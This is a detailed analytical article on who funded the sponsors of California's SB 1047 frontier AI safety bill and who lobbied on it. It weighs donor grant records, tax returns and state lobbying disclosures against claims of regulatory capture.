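# Who Funded the Fight over California's SB 1047, and Whose Interests Shaped Its Thresholds

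## SB 1047, its sponsors and the meaning of regulatory capture

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Some opponents said that wealthy donors from the effective altruism movement, or the leading AI companies, had the bill written to serve their own interests. Some supporters said that technology companies and investors had bought its defeat. These are accusations of regulatory capture, the shaping of public rules to serve a private interest instead of the public.

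### What the bill required, and of whom

The main duties fell on developers of "covered models", which the final text defined as models whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. (An operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers; the total measures how much computing went into a model.) Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, produced a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under the definition in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, developers make a reasonable estimate of the computing cost, using average market prices for cloud services when training starts.

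SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training such a model, to be able to shut it down fully and promptly and to have a written safety and security protocol. These duties come first in the bill's own summary, reprinted in *California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024). The developer would then have had to take reasonable care that the model did not cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required developers to report safety incidents, made operators of very large computing clusters identify certain customers, and started planning for CalCompute,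 a public computing cluster. The Attorney General would have enforced the law.

Few companies could have met the definition. In June 2024 the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, told readers that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the law did not apply to them if they spent less than $100 million on training, or $10 million on fine-tuning, and did not rent out a giant computing cluster. He favoured the bill, but the definition supports his claim.

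A late version of the bill text from the California Legislature directed the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to a board's approval. The agency could change the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, which rose only with inflation, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech and the anonymous *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* both note. So even if the agency had cut the compute threshold sharply, a model that cost $50 million to train would have stayed outside the law until the legislature passed another one.

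### From introduction to veto

Wiener outlined AI legislation in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May and sent it to the Assembly. Judging by the analyses listed in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, six committees across the two houses examined the bill, and each hearing gave interested parties a chance to ask for changes.

The largest revision after the Senate vote came in mid-August, when Wiener accepted amendments that addressed some of the industry's criticism. They removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". *Bill Texts*, on the public tracker LegiScan, lists amended versions dated 19 and 22 August.

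Secondary accounts disagree about the Assembly's vote on 28 August. The official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) shows 48 ayes and 16 noes. Seventy-seven members had answered the roll that morning, so 13 who were present that day have no recorded vote on the bill. Seven of the 16 noes were Democrats, and two Republicans voted aye. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version 30–9 the next day. The bill reached the Governor on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. An override takes two-thirds of each house, which in the 80-seat Assembly means 54 votes, six more than the bill had won. The legislature did not override the veto by the 30 November deadline.

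### The author and the three sponsors

In Congress and most states, a bill's "sponsor" is the legislator who introduces it. California calls that legislator the author and uses "sponsor" for an outside organisation that proposes a bill or helps to draft and promote it. National websites often use "sponsor" in the congressional sense, which causes a good deal of confusion. LegiScan, for example, is counting legislators when it labels SB 1047 a partisan bill with four Democratic sponsors and no Republican ones.

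A sponsor typically brings a bill's author an idea, often with draft language, then finds expert witnesses, gathers letters of support and lobbies other members. It cannot introduce, amend or vote on the bill. Those powers belong to legislators, and in practice the author decides which changes to accept along the way. The committees that considered SB 1047 negotiated with its author, Wiener, though sponsors may well have been present. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that he had agreed to strike two words left over from earlier drafting. In June the Assembly committee's staff listed his commitments to keep working on enforcement and whistleblower protection.

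Both committees named the same three sponsors:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund) is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research charity. The charity is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- Economic Security California Action belongs to a network of groups that campaign for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power.
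- Encode Justice, which later shortened its name to Encode, is a youth-led organisation that began with campaigns against unfair uses of algorithms.

Organisations commonly sponsor bills in California. Sponsorship shows that an organisation wanted the bill and worked on it, but not where the organisation got its money. A sponsor doesn't have to donate to anyone, and the people who fund it may not have heard of the bill. Grant records and tax returns can show who funded these three sponsors.

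The donors whom critics had in mind came mostly from effective altruism, a movement with roots in academic philosophy at Oxford around 2010. Its adherents try to do the most good they can with their money and time. Much of the movement's money has gone to global health and farm animal welfare, but some of its largest donors also fund work on catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was a leading funder of AI safety groups in 2024. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The movement has no membership list, and many people who worry about AI have no connection with it, so calling a person or group "effective altruist" is a weak substitute for a record of who paid them.

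### What economists mean by capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the rules then work mainly to its benefit. Many economists had previously assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. In Stigler's account, the state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, and the industry gives politicians votes and resources in return. The industry tends to win because each firm has a lot at stake, while the cost to any one member of the public is too small to be worth organising against.

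Keeping out competitors is the item on Stigler's list that matters most for SB 1047. Paperwork and audits cost a small firm proportionally more than a large one, so an established company may welcome rules that it can afford and its rivals cannot. But a rule that exempts everyone who spends less than $100 million costs the small firm nothing directly, so a company seeking shelter from smaller rivals ought to want a low threshold and resist raising it. Small firms could still be harmed indirectly, because they often build on large models that others release freely, and they would suffer if the law made the owners of those models stop releasing them. The established company would benefit overall only if its gain from that harm exceeded the cost of its own obligations.

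Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added a second party in his 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists". His example was the American laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a commercial reason to support them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not have to meet, or even approve of each other. In the case of SB 1047, the Baptists would be people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be large AI developers.

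Yandle's pattern is easy to overuse. Nearly every regulation leaves some company better off than its competitors, so one can nearly always find a bootlegger after the fact. To support the charge, one has to show that the company expected to gain and acted to get the rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a similar standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013): the regulated industry must have intended and acted to turn policy away from the public interest and towards its own. Their volume also covers what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, in which an industry uses its influence to weaken regulation rather than to raise barriers against rivals.

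Most of this literature concerns agencies that operate for years and grow close to the firms they oversee. SB 1047 might have created such an agency. In the June version, one of the five seats on the board above the new regulator would have gone to someone from the AI industry and another to someone from the open-source community, and the regulator would have reset the compute threshold every year. The Governor vetoed the bill, so no such body ever met. Any capture must have happened while legislators were writing the bill or while the Governor was deciding on it.

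### Three claims and the evidence each needs

People who said that SB 1047 was captured were making at least three different claims, and evidence for one can count against another.

One claim is that donors captured the bill, because effective-altruist money paid for the organisations that wrote it and the text followed the donors' beliefs. This stretches the meaning of capture, since Stigler's captors seek profit. A donor who gives money away to prevent a catastrophe is on the face of it a "Baptist", Bruce Yandle's term for someone who supports regulation on moral grounds. This would be capture in the strict sense only if the donors also stood to gain, for example through shares in an AI company. Otherwise the claim is a complaint about the political power of the rich, which may be fair but is a separate issue.

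Another view is that the leading AI companies captured the bill to burden their rivals. If so, we would expect them to have asked for the bill, or at least its main features, and to have found it cheaper to comply with than their competitors did. Some of the early text fits poorly with this view. The versions before the committees in April and June required developers who sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices, and prohibited anticompetitive conduct in setting them. It would be odd for a dominant seller to request these rules. The opponents listed in both committees' papers were industry associations, which also fits poorly with this view, although the Senate committee counted "a host of tech companies" among the supporters.

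The remaining claim is that corrosive capture by industry defeated the bill. If it is true, the record should show a different pattern, in which companies and investors asked for a weaker bill or none, then got what they asked for through the bill's text or a veto.

Showing that money influenced SB 1047 in any of these ways requires tracing the money to an identifiable actor, showing that the actor made a request, and showing that the request led to a change in the bill's text or outcome.

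If the money cannot be traced to an actor, that actor may still have been influential, but nobody can say on whose behalf. American advocacy groups known as 501(c)(4)s may lobby freely and do not have to disclose their donors, so a gap in such a group's funding record is not evidence that it received no money. A grant to a research charity is also not the same as a grant to its lobbying affiliate.

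If an actor received money but there is no record of a request, the funding shows at most that the funder liked the actor's opinions. Letters, testimony and lobbying reports that name the bill can all document a request, but agreement alone can't. Any of the sponsors might have written the Assembly committee staff's description of the bill's risk assessments as "the bare minimum that Californians should expect", but legislative staff can reach a view without anyone asking them to.

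If an actor's request is on record and the bill did not change, the actor had access but failed to get its way. Influence is harder to establish when a change matches a request several parties had made, or when the bill's author might have made the change anyway. Timing helps to trace the source of a change, as does wording that appears in a letter before it appears in the bill. The only evidence for the veto is one official's decision and his account of it, with no text to compare.

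Which link is hardest to establish depends on the claim. A bill's sponsors ask for it and help write it, so their request and its effect on the text are established almost by definition. The case against the donors therefore rests on the money and on whether they had any say in what the sponsors asked for. The companies that fought the bill spent their own money and made their demands openly, but it still has to be shown that their spending, rather than the arguments or the Governor's own judgment, produced the result. The claim that leading AI companies wrote the bill for themselves depends on whether they ever asked for it.

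Even a complete chain of evidence would establish influence but not capture. Safety groups and companies alike can pay lobbyists, win an amendment, and leave the public better off. Deciding whether they did requires judging how dangerous the largest models are and what the precautions would cost, which disclosure forms don't cover.

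## Grant records and tax returns: who paid for the sponsoring groups

The grant lists that some donors publish and the tax returns that American nonprofits file every year help show who financed the sponsors of SB 1047. These records are enough to correct a figure that circulated during the fight over the bill. They may not identify everyone who paid for the campaign, because the sponsor at the centre of the accusations is a type of organisation that can keep its donors' names private.

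### What nonprofits disclose, and when

Most sizeable nonprofits file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and anyone may ask for a copy. The form lists an organisation's income, its spending by category, the pay of its directors and best-paid staff, and the larger grants it made. Nonprofits name their large donors on an attachment, Schedule B, which most can keep from the public, though private foundations cannot. Outsiders can therefore usually see which groups a foundation funded, but they can seldom see who funded an advocacy group.

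The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes itself as a 501(c)(4). Donors to such groups get no tax deduction, and since 2020 the IRS has not required the groups to report donors' names, even confidentially. American law has long protected this kind of privacy. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members faced violence and the loss of their jobs. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state attorney general their donor lists.

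Even a charity's money can be hard to trace. Many wealthy people give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a large charity that makes gifts on their advice, and tax records then name that charity as the giver. Some donors publish lists of their grants, which can show who made these gifts, but the lists are voluntary and may be incomplete.

Tax returns also arrive late. According to its profile on Cause IQ, a commercial database of nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's first return, for 2023, reached the IRS on 15 November 2024, nearly seven weeks after the veto. The signature on its return for 2024, the year of the bill, is dated 17 November 2025, according to Siviq, a website that republishes such filings. Legislators therefore could not have looked up the Action Fund's finances in a tax return before voting on SB 1047.

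An amount is "documented" here if it appears in the donor's own list of grants or the recipient's tax return, or in a faithful copy of either. It is "reported" if it comes from someone else, such as a party to a lawsuit or a company that compiles filings. Amounts with neither kind of source are unknown.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS

Critics of the bill often pointed to Open Philanthropy's support for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the research charity to which the Action Fund is affiliated. Some put it at "nearly $10m". Four grants are documented:

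- Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* covers $5,160,000 in November 2022, for general support.
- Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* covers $1,433,000 in February 2023, for a research fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes.
- Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* covers $4,025,729 in April 2023, again for general support.
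- Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* covers $1,866,559 in October 2023, for about one more year of operations.

Open Philanthropy recommended the grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid for them. The money is the same whether a record lists it under Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

The four grants total $12,485,288, so "nearly $10m" is too low by at least $2.5 million. The critics may have relied on tax data. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from Form 990s, lists two grants from Good Ventures totaling $9,185,729, which is exactly the sum of the first two general-support grants.

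Critics made a more serious mistake if they treated this as money for the bill's sponsor. All four grants went to the charity, and Open Philanthropy made the first three before the Action Fund existed. The fourth came four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant", a final payment that gives a recipient time to find other funders. None of this rules out an unpublished gift to the Action Fund from Open Philanthropy or from Moskovitz and Tuna personally.

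### FTX, Jaan Tallinn and the charity's other donors

CAIS also took money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In October 2023, the bankrupt company's new management filed a motion seeking information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to CAIS, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that FTX made the payments between May and September 2022. FTX's lawyers told the court that CAIS had refused to account for the payments voluntarily.

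The $6.5 million is FTX's figure, so it counts as reported, but it is plausible. Cause IQ lists CAIS's total 2022 income as $6,660,060. If that includes the FTX money, CAIS received almost nothing else that year. That would fit Grantable's data, which date both of Good Ventures' general-support payments to 2023, even though Open Philanthropy awarded the first in November 2022.

It is not known what happened to the FTX money. Managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made before it failed, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. FTX's managers collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, but it is unclear whether CAIS was among them.

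The other large donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. He gives through the Survival & Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose changing panels of assessors recommend grants. The assessors use Tallinn's published priorities as a guide but can recommend grants outside them. SFF lists $931,000 from Tallinn to CAIS in its two 2023 rounds and $2,446,000 in 2024. Of the 2024 money, $300,000 was for research and analysis relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the federal agency that controls technology exports, and the rest was general support. SFF dates the grants by round and does not say when the money arrived.

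For the purpose of tracing money, it is reasonable to count Tallinn as an effective-altruist source because of what he funds, whether or not he calls himself an effective altruist. SFF's list shows him supporting several of the movement's central institutions, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It also shows him giving $1 million to the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, so not all of his giving goes to the movement.

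Grantable lists a further $2,505,740 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts donor-advised funds, including one of SFF's. Some or all of this money may therefore have come from Tallinn, and adding it to SFF's figures risks counting the same gifts twice.

A few smaller donors have no obvious place in the movement. Grantable lists $360,869 from Georgetown University and $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit, both in 2024. The OpenAI gift is weak evidence that a leading AI company was paying for the bill, because it went to the research charity and was small compared with the other grants, and because OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 that August.

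Together, Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and FTX directed roughly $22 million to CAIS between 2022 and 2024, or about $16 million if FTX recovered everything it had sent. The critics were right that the charity depended heavily on donors linked to effective altruism, though they cited a much smaller figure.

### The CAIS Action Fund

Cause IQ dates the formation of the Action Fund to July 2023. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel during the fight over SB 1047, has said that inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, helped to prompt its creation. Wiener outlined his AI legislation that September, which is consistent with Calvin's account. If Calvin is right, a legislator's interest came before the lobbying group, which weakens the claim that donors set up the group to press a bill on him. But Calvin was an insider with a reason to give this account, and it leaves open who first proposed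 the bill's main features. A charity that expected to spend months working on legislation would have had good legal reasons to create an affiliate, regardless of who approached whom first.

The new group took in $718,870 in 2023 and spent $139,139, according to Cause IQ. In 2024, according to the return that Siviq reproduces, it raised $3,532,366 in contributions, earned $44,787 on its investments and spent $2,394,762. It had four employees that year. Varun Krovi, the executive director, received $293,975 in pay and benefits, and Calvin received $132,280. Dan Hendrycks, who also runs CAIS and had a stake in the AI safety company Gray Swan, was the unpaid president and worked about five hours a week.

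The Action Fund's documented spending gives some idea of what sort of campaign this was. It paid $501,237 in lobbying fees, $476,914 for legal services, $765,098 for other outside services and $164 for advertising. It also received donated services and facilities worth $98,798, but the return does not identify who provided them.

How much of this went to SB 1047 is unknown. The Action Fund said in its return that it had co-sponsored the bill, but it did not divide its costs by bill, and it also worked on federal policy. Its total spending for 2024 is therefore the most it could have spent on the campaign that year. The lobbying spending it reported to California is a separate, narrower measure.

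In the published copy of the return, every donor field on Schedule B reads "RESTRICTED", but SFF's list shows grants from Tallinn. He gave the Action Fund $420,000 in the second round of 2023 and two more grants in 2024, of $1,000,000 and $1,621,000, both for general support. If the Action Fund received all three by the end of 2024, Tallinn supplied about 72% of the $4,251,236 in contributions that it raised in its first two years. If the largest grant arrived only in 2025, his share falls to about a third.

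In either case, Tallinn is the Action Fund's largest publicly named donor, and he, not Open Philanthropy, is the documented link between effective-altruist money and the sponsor. At least $1.2 million of the contributions came from donors whose names are unknown and who may or may not have had any connection with effective altruism.

The timing of the gifts also limits how much of the campaign they could have funded. The Action Fund ended 2024 with $1,762,122 in net assets, about two-fifths of all the money it had ever raised. Donations that arrived after the veto on 29 September cannot have paid for the campaign, though a promise of money may have let the group spend more freely beforehand. SFF lists another $772,000 from Tallinn in 2025, which also came too late to fund the campaign.

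Tallinn also funded others who took part in the public debate. SFF lists $442,000 from him in 2024 to the AI Policy Institute, which polled Californians about the bill. It also lists a $200,000 "unconditional gift" to Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote the favourable guide to SB 1047. Nothing ties either payment to the bill, but Mowshowitz shared a donor with one of its sponsors, which is relevant when weighing his defence of it.

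### Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action

The money behind the other two sponsors is much less clear. SFF lists one grant to Encode Justice before the end of 2024, $50,000 from Tallinn for general support. It names the March On Foundation as the charity that received the money on Encode's behalf. Young organisations often use this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, before they have their own tax exemption. The gift then appears in the host charity's accounts, so a search only for tax returns under Encode's name could miss it.

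In 2025 Tallinn gave $516,000, about ten times the earlier amount, to Encode under its later legal name, Encode AI Corporation. Encode's part in SB 1047 may well have raised its standing with donors, but a 2025 grant cannot have paid for a 2024 campaign, so critics are wrong to count the $516,000 as funding for the bill.

Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that grew out of the Economic Security Project, which Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz, helped to start in 2016. The network's economic causes are not typical of effective altruism, and the group did not begin as an AI safety organisation, so it is unlikely that AI safety donors created it. But this history does not show who funded the group in 2023 and 2024.

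The table covers funding for the three sponsors up to the end of 2024. "Not researched" does not rule out a record or a payment.

| Sponsor | Income and spending | Money from effective-altruist sources | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | 2023: income $718,870, spending $139,139. 2024: income $3,577,153, spending $2,394,762. Documented | Tallinn: $420,000 (2023) and $2,621,000 (2024). Documented, but payment dates unknown | At least $1.2 million in contributions. Amount calculated from documented figures; donors unknown |
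| Encode Justice | Not researched | Tallinn: $50,000 (2024). Documented, but payment date unknown. Any others not researched | Not researched |
| Economic Security California Action | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

On this evidence, one of the three sponsors relied substantially on an effective-altruist donor and another received a small grant from the same man, so neither was independent of the movement. The evidence does not show that the movement financed the third.

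### Following one research grant

Some of the money that went to CAIS was for work other than SB 1047, so the total can't be counted as spending on the bill. Open Philanthropy recommended the February 2023 grant of $1,433,000 for a fellowship in which philosophers would research topics related to AI safety. The grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to withstand inputs designed to fool it, and prizes for competitions at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

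Good Ventures awarded the money five months before the Action Fund existed and a year before Wiener introduced the bill. The conference whose prizes it was funding had already taken place. The money could have reached the SB 1047 campaign only if CAIS had moved it from the fellowship into its general budget, and from there to the Action Fund or to lobbyists. The first step would have broken the terms of the grant, and neither the grant notice nor the Action Fund's return contains any sign that CAIS took it. The evidence therefore supports counting this grant's direct contribution to SB 1047 as zero.

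Much of the charity's other work had equally little to do with the bill. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another database profile, describes a cluster of 256 A100s, chips for training AI models, that CAIS let outside researchers use for free. In 2023 the cluster served more than 200 researchers on 63 projects. A critic who counts every dollar given to CAIS as money for the bill is including money for this cluster.

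A good reply is that money is interchangeable, so a donor who pays for a fellowship that CAIS would have run anyway leaves CAIS with $1,433,000 to spend on something else. This argument fails if CAIS would not have run the fellowship without the grant, and only people inside CAIS in early 2023 would know which was the case.

The reply is much stronger for general support, which made up $11,052,288, or 89%, of the four grants. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) could use that money for anything within its charitable purposes. In *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing its year, CAIS wrote that reducing the risks from AI required both research and regulation, and it listed advocacy as one of its three areas of work. Good Ventures' notice of April 2023 also mentions advocacy, so the donors knew they were supporting an organisation that wanted new laws.

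A private foundation faces a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, but it may give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. The charity's own lobbying is also limited. If it opts for a fixed ceiling, it may spend on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remainder, to a maximum of $1 million. Under that ceiling, a charity that spent $8 million a year could spend $550,000 on lobbying, slightly more than the Action Fund paid in lobbying fees in 2024. So the legal boundary between the charity and its affiliate did not by itself prevent general support from funding lobbying.

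General support pays for staff and helps build an organisation's reputation. CAIS became one of the best-known organisations in the field when it published its statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Two months later, the Action Fund opened under the same president and almost the same name. A new lobbying group with four employees would ordinarily have struggled to get a state senator's attention. Open Philanthropy's money helped build the reputation that the Action Fund started with, but tax returns don't record the value of that benefit.

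It is reasonable to argue from this that Open Philanthropy made the campaign easier. But this does not show that Open Philanthropy influenced what the campaign asked for, and the exit grant suggests it did not. That grant kept CAIS running for about a year from October 2023, which covers the whole time the bill was under consideration. A funder who wanted to steer the sponsor during that year would have had more leverage by offering the prospect of another grant.

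## Lobbying disclosures: what each side reported spending in Sacramento

The CAIS Action Fund's tax return combines its 2024 lobbying in Washington and Sacramento into one figure. California's lobbying reports cover only state government, name bills, and follow the same rules for companies and advocacy groups. A report that lists SB 1047 is good evidence that the organisation tried to influence the bill or the Governor's decision on it, but poor evidence of how much it spent doing so.

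### How the reports work

In California, an organisation that pays lobbyists to influence state officials is a "lobbyist employer". Every quarter it tells the Secretary of State which bills it lobbied on, which agencies it lobbied, and how much it spent in total. It doesn't have to divide that total by bill, according to CalMatters (2024), a news organisation that covers state politics. Lobbying firms file separate reports listing each client's fee and the bills they worked on for that client, but these don't divide the fee by bill either.

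Meta spent nearly $366,000 on lobbying from July to September 2024, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). The California Target Book, a political database that reproduces state filings, shows that Meta listed SB 1047 along with 29 other bills and a set of draft privacy rules, so the total doesn't show how much it spent on SB 1047. Meta had no reason to divide its effort evenly, which would have put about $12,000 on each item. It had threatened to remove news from Facebook and Instagram if California made it pay publishers. It was also lobbying on a bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children, and the amendments to that bill closely followed Meta's recommendations, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

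The lobbying firms' reports are sometimes more informative, because a firm may work on only a few subjects for a client. Meta paid Public Policy Advocates $31,250 in the third quarter, and the firm listed just two bills, SB 1047 and a bill on children's use of social media, along with the privacy rules. Few entries give a closer estimate of spending on SB 1047, but even this fee may not reflect work on the bill. Meta had paid the firm more, $52,083, in the previous quarter, when the firm did not list SB 1047 among its work for Meta.

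Most entries also give only the bill's number, without saying which side the organisation was on. The California Land Title Association was an exception, writing "Oppose" beside SB 1047. Not every organisation that listed the bill opposed it. TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation of the technology industry, listed it too, and its chief program officer told KQED that the bill's passage was important progress.

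Some of the bill lists in these reports are out of date. Amazon's report for October to December 2024 includes SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed on 29 September. An override was possible until 30 November, so Amazon could have had some reason to keep lobbying. But one of its lobbying firms, Ballard Partners, described its work in the same words as in the previous quarter, which suggests that someone copied the old entry. TechEquity's coalition report for January to March 2025 repeats its entire list from the previous summer, including SB 1047, which was dead by then.

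Much public campaigning never appears in these reports. California counts an advertisement as lobbying if it urges people to contact officials, so one that only attacks a bill can be left out. For a later fight in Sacramento, Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, took lobbying totals from state filings and digital advertising figures from Meta's public library of political ads. The American Innovators Network, a coalition led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, reported $40,000 of lobbying in the first half of 2025 and spent more than $50,000 on digital advertisements in about three months that summer. The periods differ, so the two sums aren't strictly comparable, but someone reading only the lobbying reports could have missed more than half of the coalition's spending. Campaign contributions,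 which Google also made in September 2024, are reported on other forms.

The third-quarter lobbying reports, which covered SB 1047's final amendments, last votes and veto, came too late to inform the decision on the bill. They were due on 31 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024), a month after Newsom's veto. He and the legislators could have looked up what companies spent in the spring, but not what they were spending while the bill was on his desk.

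### Google's $10.7 million

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying from July to September 2024, more than any other lobbyist employer in the state. It had spent $6.2 million in total from 2005 to 2023. Google opposed SB 1047 during that quarter, but it spent most of the $10.7 million for a different purpose.

For two years Google had been fighting proposals to make technology platforms pay for news. Assembly Bill 886, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have required large platforms to pay California news outlets a fee for using their work or negotiate payment with them. Senator Steve Glazer separately proposed charging the platforms, which he estimated would raise $500 million a year for the outlets. In August 2024, Wicks announced a deal instead. Google would provide $55 million over five years for a newsroom fund and $70 million for an artificial intelligence accelerator,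 and the state would add $70 million to the newsroom fund. Glazer, who did not support the deal, said that Google's lobbying reflected "the cheaper alternative". Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying, compared with a possible charge of several hundred million dollars a year.

Google's report shows where most of the money went:

- $7 million to the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group.
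- $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association.

Both associations advertised against the news bills on television and social media. Apart from the two payments, Google spent about $0.95 million.

CCIA also lobbied on SB 1047, one of 25 bills listed in its report for the quarter, so Google's $7 million could in principle have paid for work against the bill. But the two associations spent $9.7 million on media consulting, according to LAist's *Lobbying activity this past summer cost a record-breaking $168 million* (2024), and their advertisements opposed the news bills. That leaves only about $50,000 of Google's $9.75 million, which may just be a rounding error. CCIA could have paid for its work on SB 1047 from its other income.

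The remaining $0.95 million covered more than 30 bills, the Governor's office and several state agencies. Some of it went towards fighting SB 1047, as CalMatters reported, but Google did not disclose how much. Google had spent an average of about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, so its spending apart from the two payments rose by roughly $690,000 over the summer. That increase can't be attributed to SB 1047 either, because Google also needed its lobbyists for the news bills, which it was negotiating over until late in the session.

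Wiener thought Google's lobbyists were more concerned with the news bills. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he told reporters, adding that Google's opposition to SB 1047 was "much more online and on social media". His account deserves some weight, because the author of a vetoed bill had little to gain by playing down the lobbying against it. But he would not have seen all of it, since companies can lobby other legislators without telling a bill's author. During September the person they most needed to persuade was the Governor, so Wiener's remark is better evidence about lobbying in the Capitol that summer than about lobbying of the Governor's office afterwards.

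His remark also suggests that the $0.95 million may understate Google's campaign. If Google campaigned against SB 1047 mostly in public, the lobbying report may cover only a small part of that effort. The headline figure still greatly overstates lobbying against the bill.

### Who reported lobbying on SB 1047

The table covers the main companies and associations in the dispute and the bill's three sponsors. A "total" is all the lobbying spending an organisation reported for the quarter, on every subject. A "firm" figure is the amount the organisation paid to outside lobbying firms that listed SB 1047 among their work for it. The total includes these payments, so the two figures overlap. "Unconfirmed" means that no amount has been traced to a state filing, not that the amount is zero.

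| Organisation | January–March 2024 | April–June 2024 | July–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Total: about $261,000 (average of two quarters) | Total: about $261,000 (average of two quarters) | Total: $10.7 million, or about $0.95 million without the two association payments |
| Meta | Firm: $48,000 | Listed the bill; amount unconfirmed | Total: nearly $366,000. Firm: $31,250 |
| Amazon | Unconfirmed | Firm: $34,500 | Total: over $918,000. Four firms: $192,429 |
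| Microsoft | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Listed the bill; amount unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring; amount unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Unconfirmed | $39,750, unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Y Combinator | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Chamber of Progress | Firm: $30,000 | Two firms: $25,000 | Firm: $45,000 |
| TechNet | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
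| California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Firm: $15,000 |
| CAIS Action Fund | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Economic Security California Action | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Encode Justice | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Amazon's figures are the largest after Google's. They come partly from California Target Book's *AB 1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018*, a page about another bill Amazon lobbied on. In the third quarter, Amazon paid $192,429, about a fifth of its total, to four firms that listed SB 1047: Ballard Partners, California Advisors, Boot Advocacy and Pinnacle Advocacy. California Advisors also listed 18 other bills and some work on a climate disclosure law for Amazon. Ballard listed only five other bills, plus alcohol policy, and contacted the Governor's office as well as the legislature. None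 of the four firms recorded whether Amazon wanted SB 1047 signed or vetoed.

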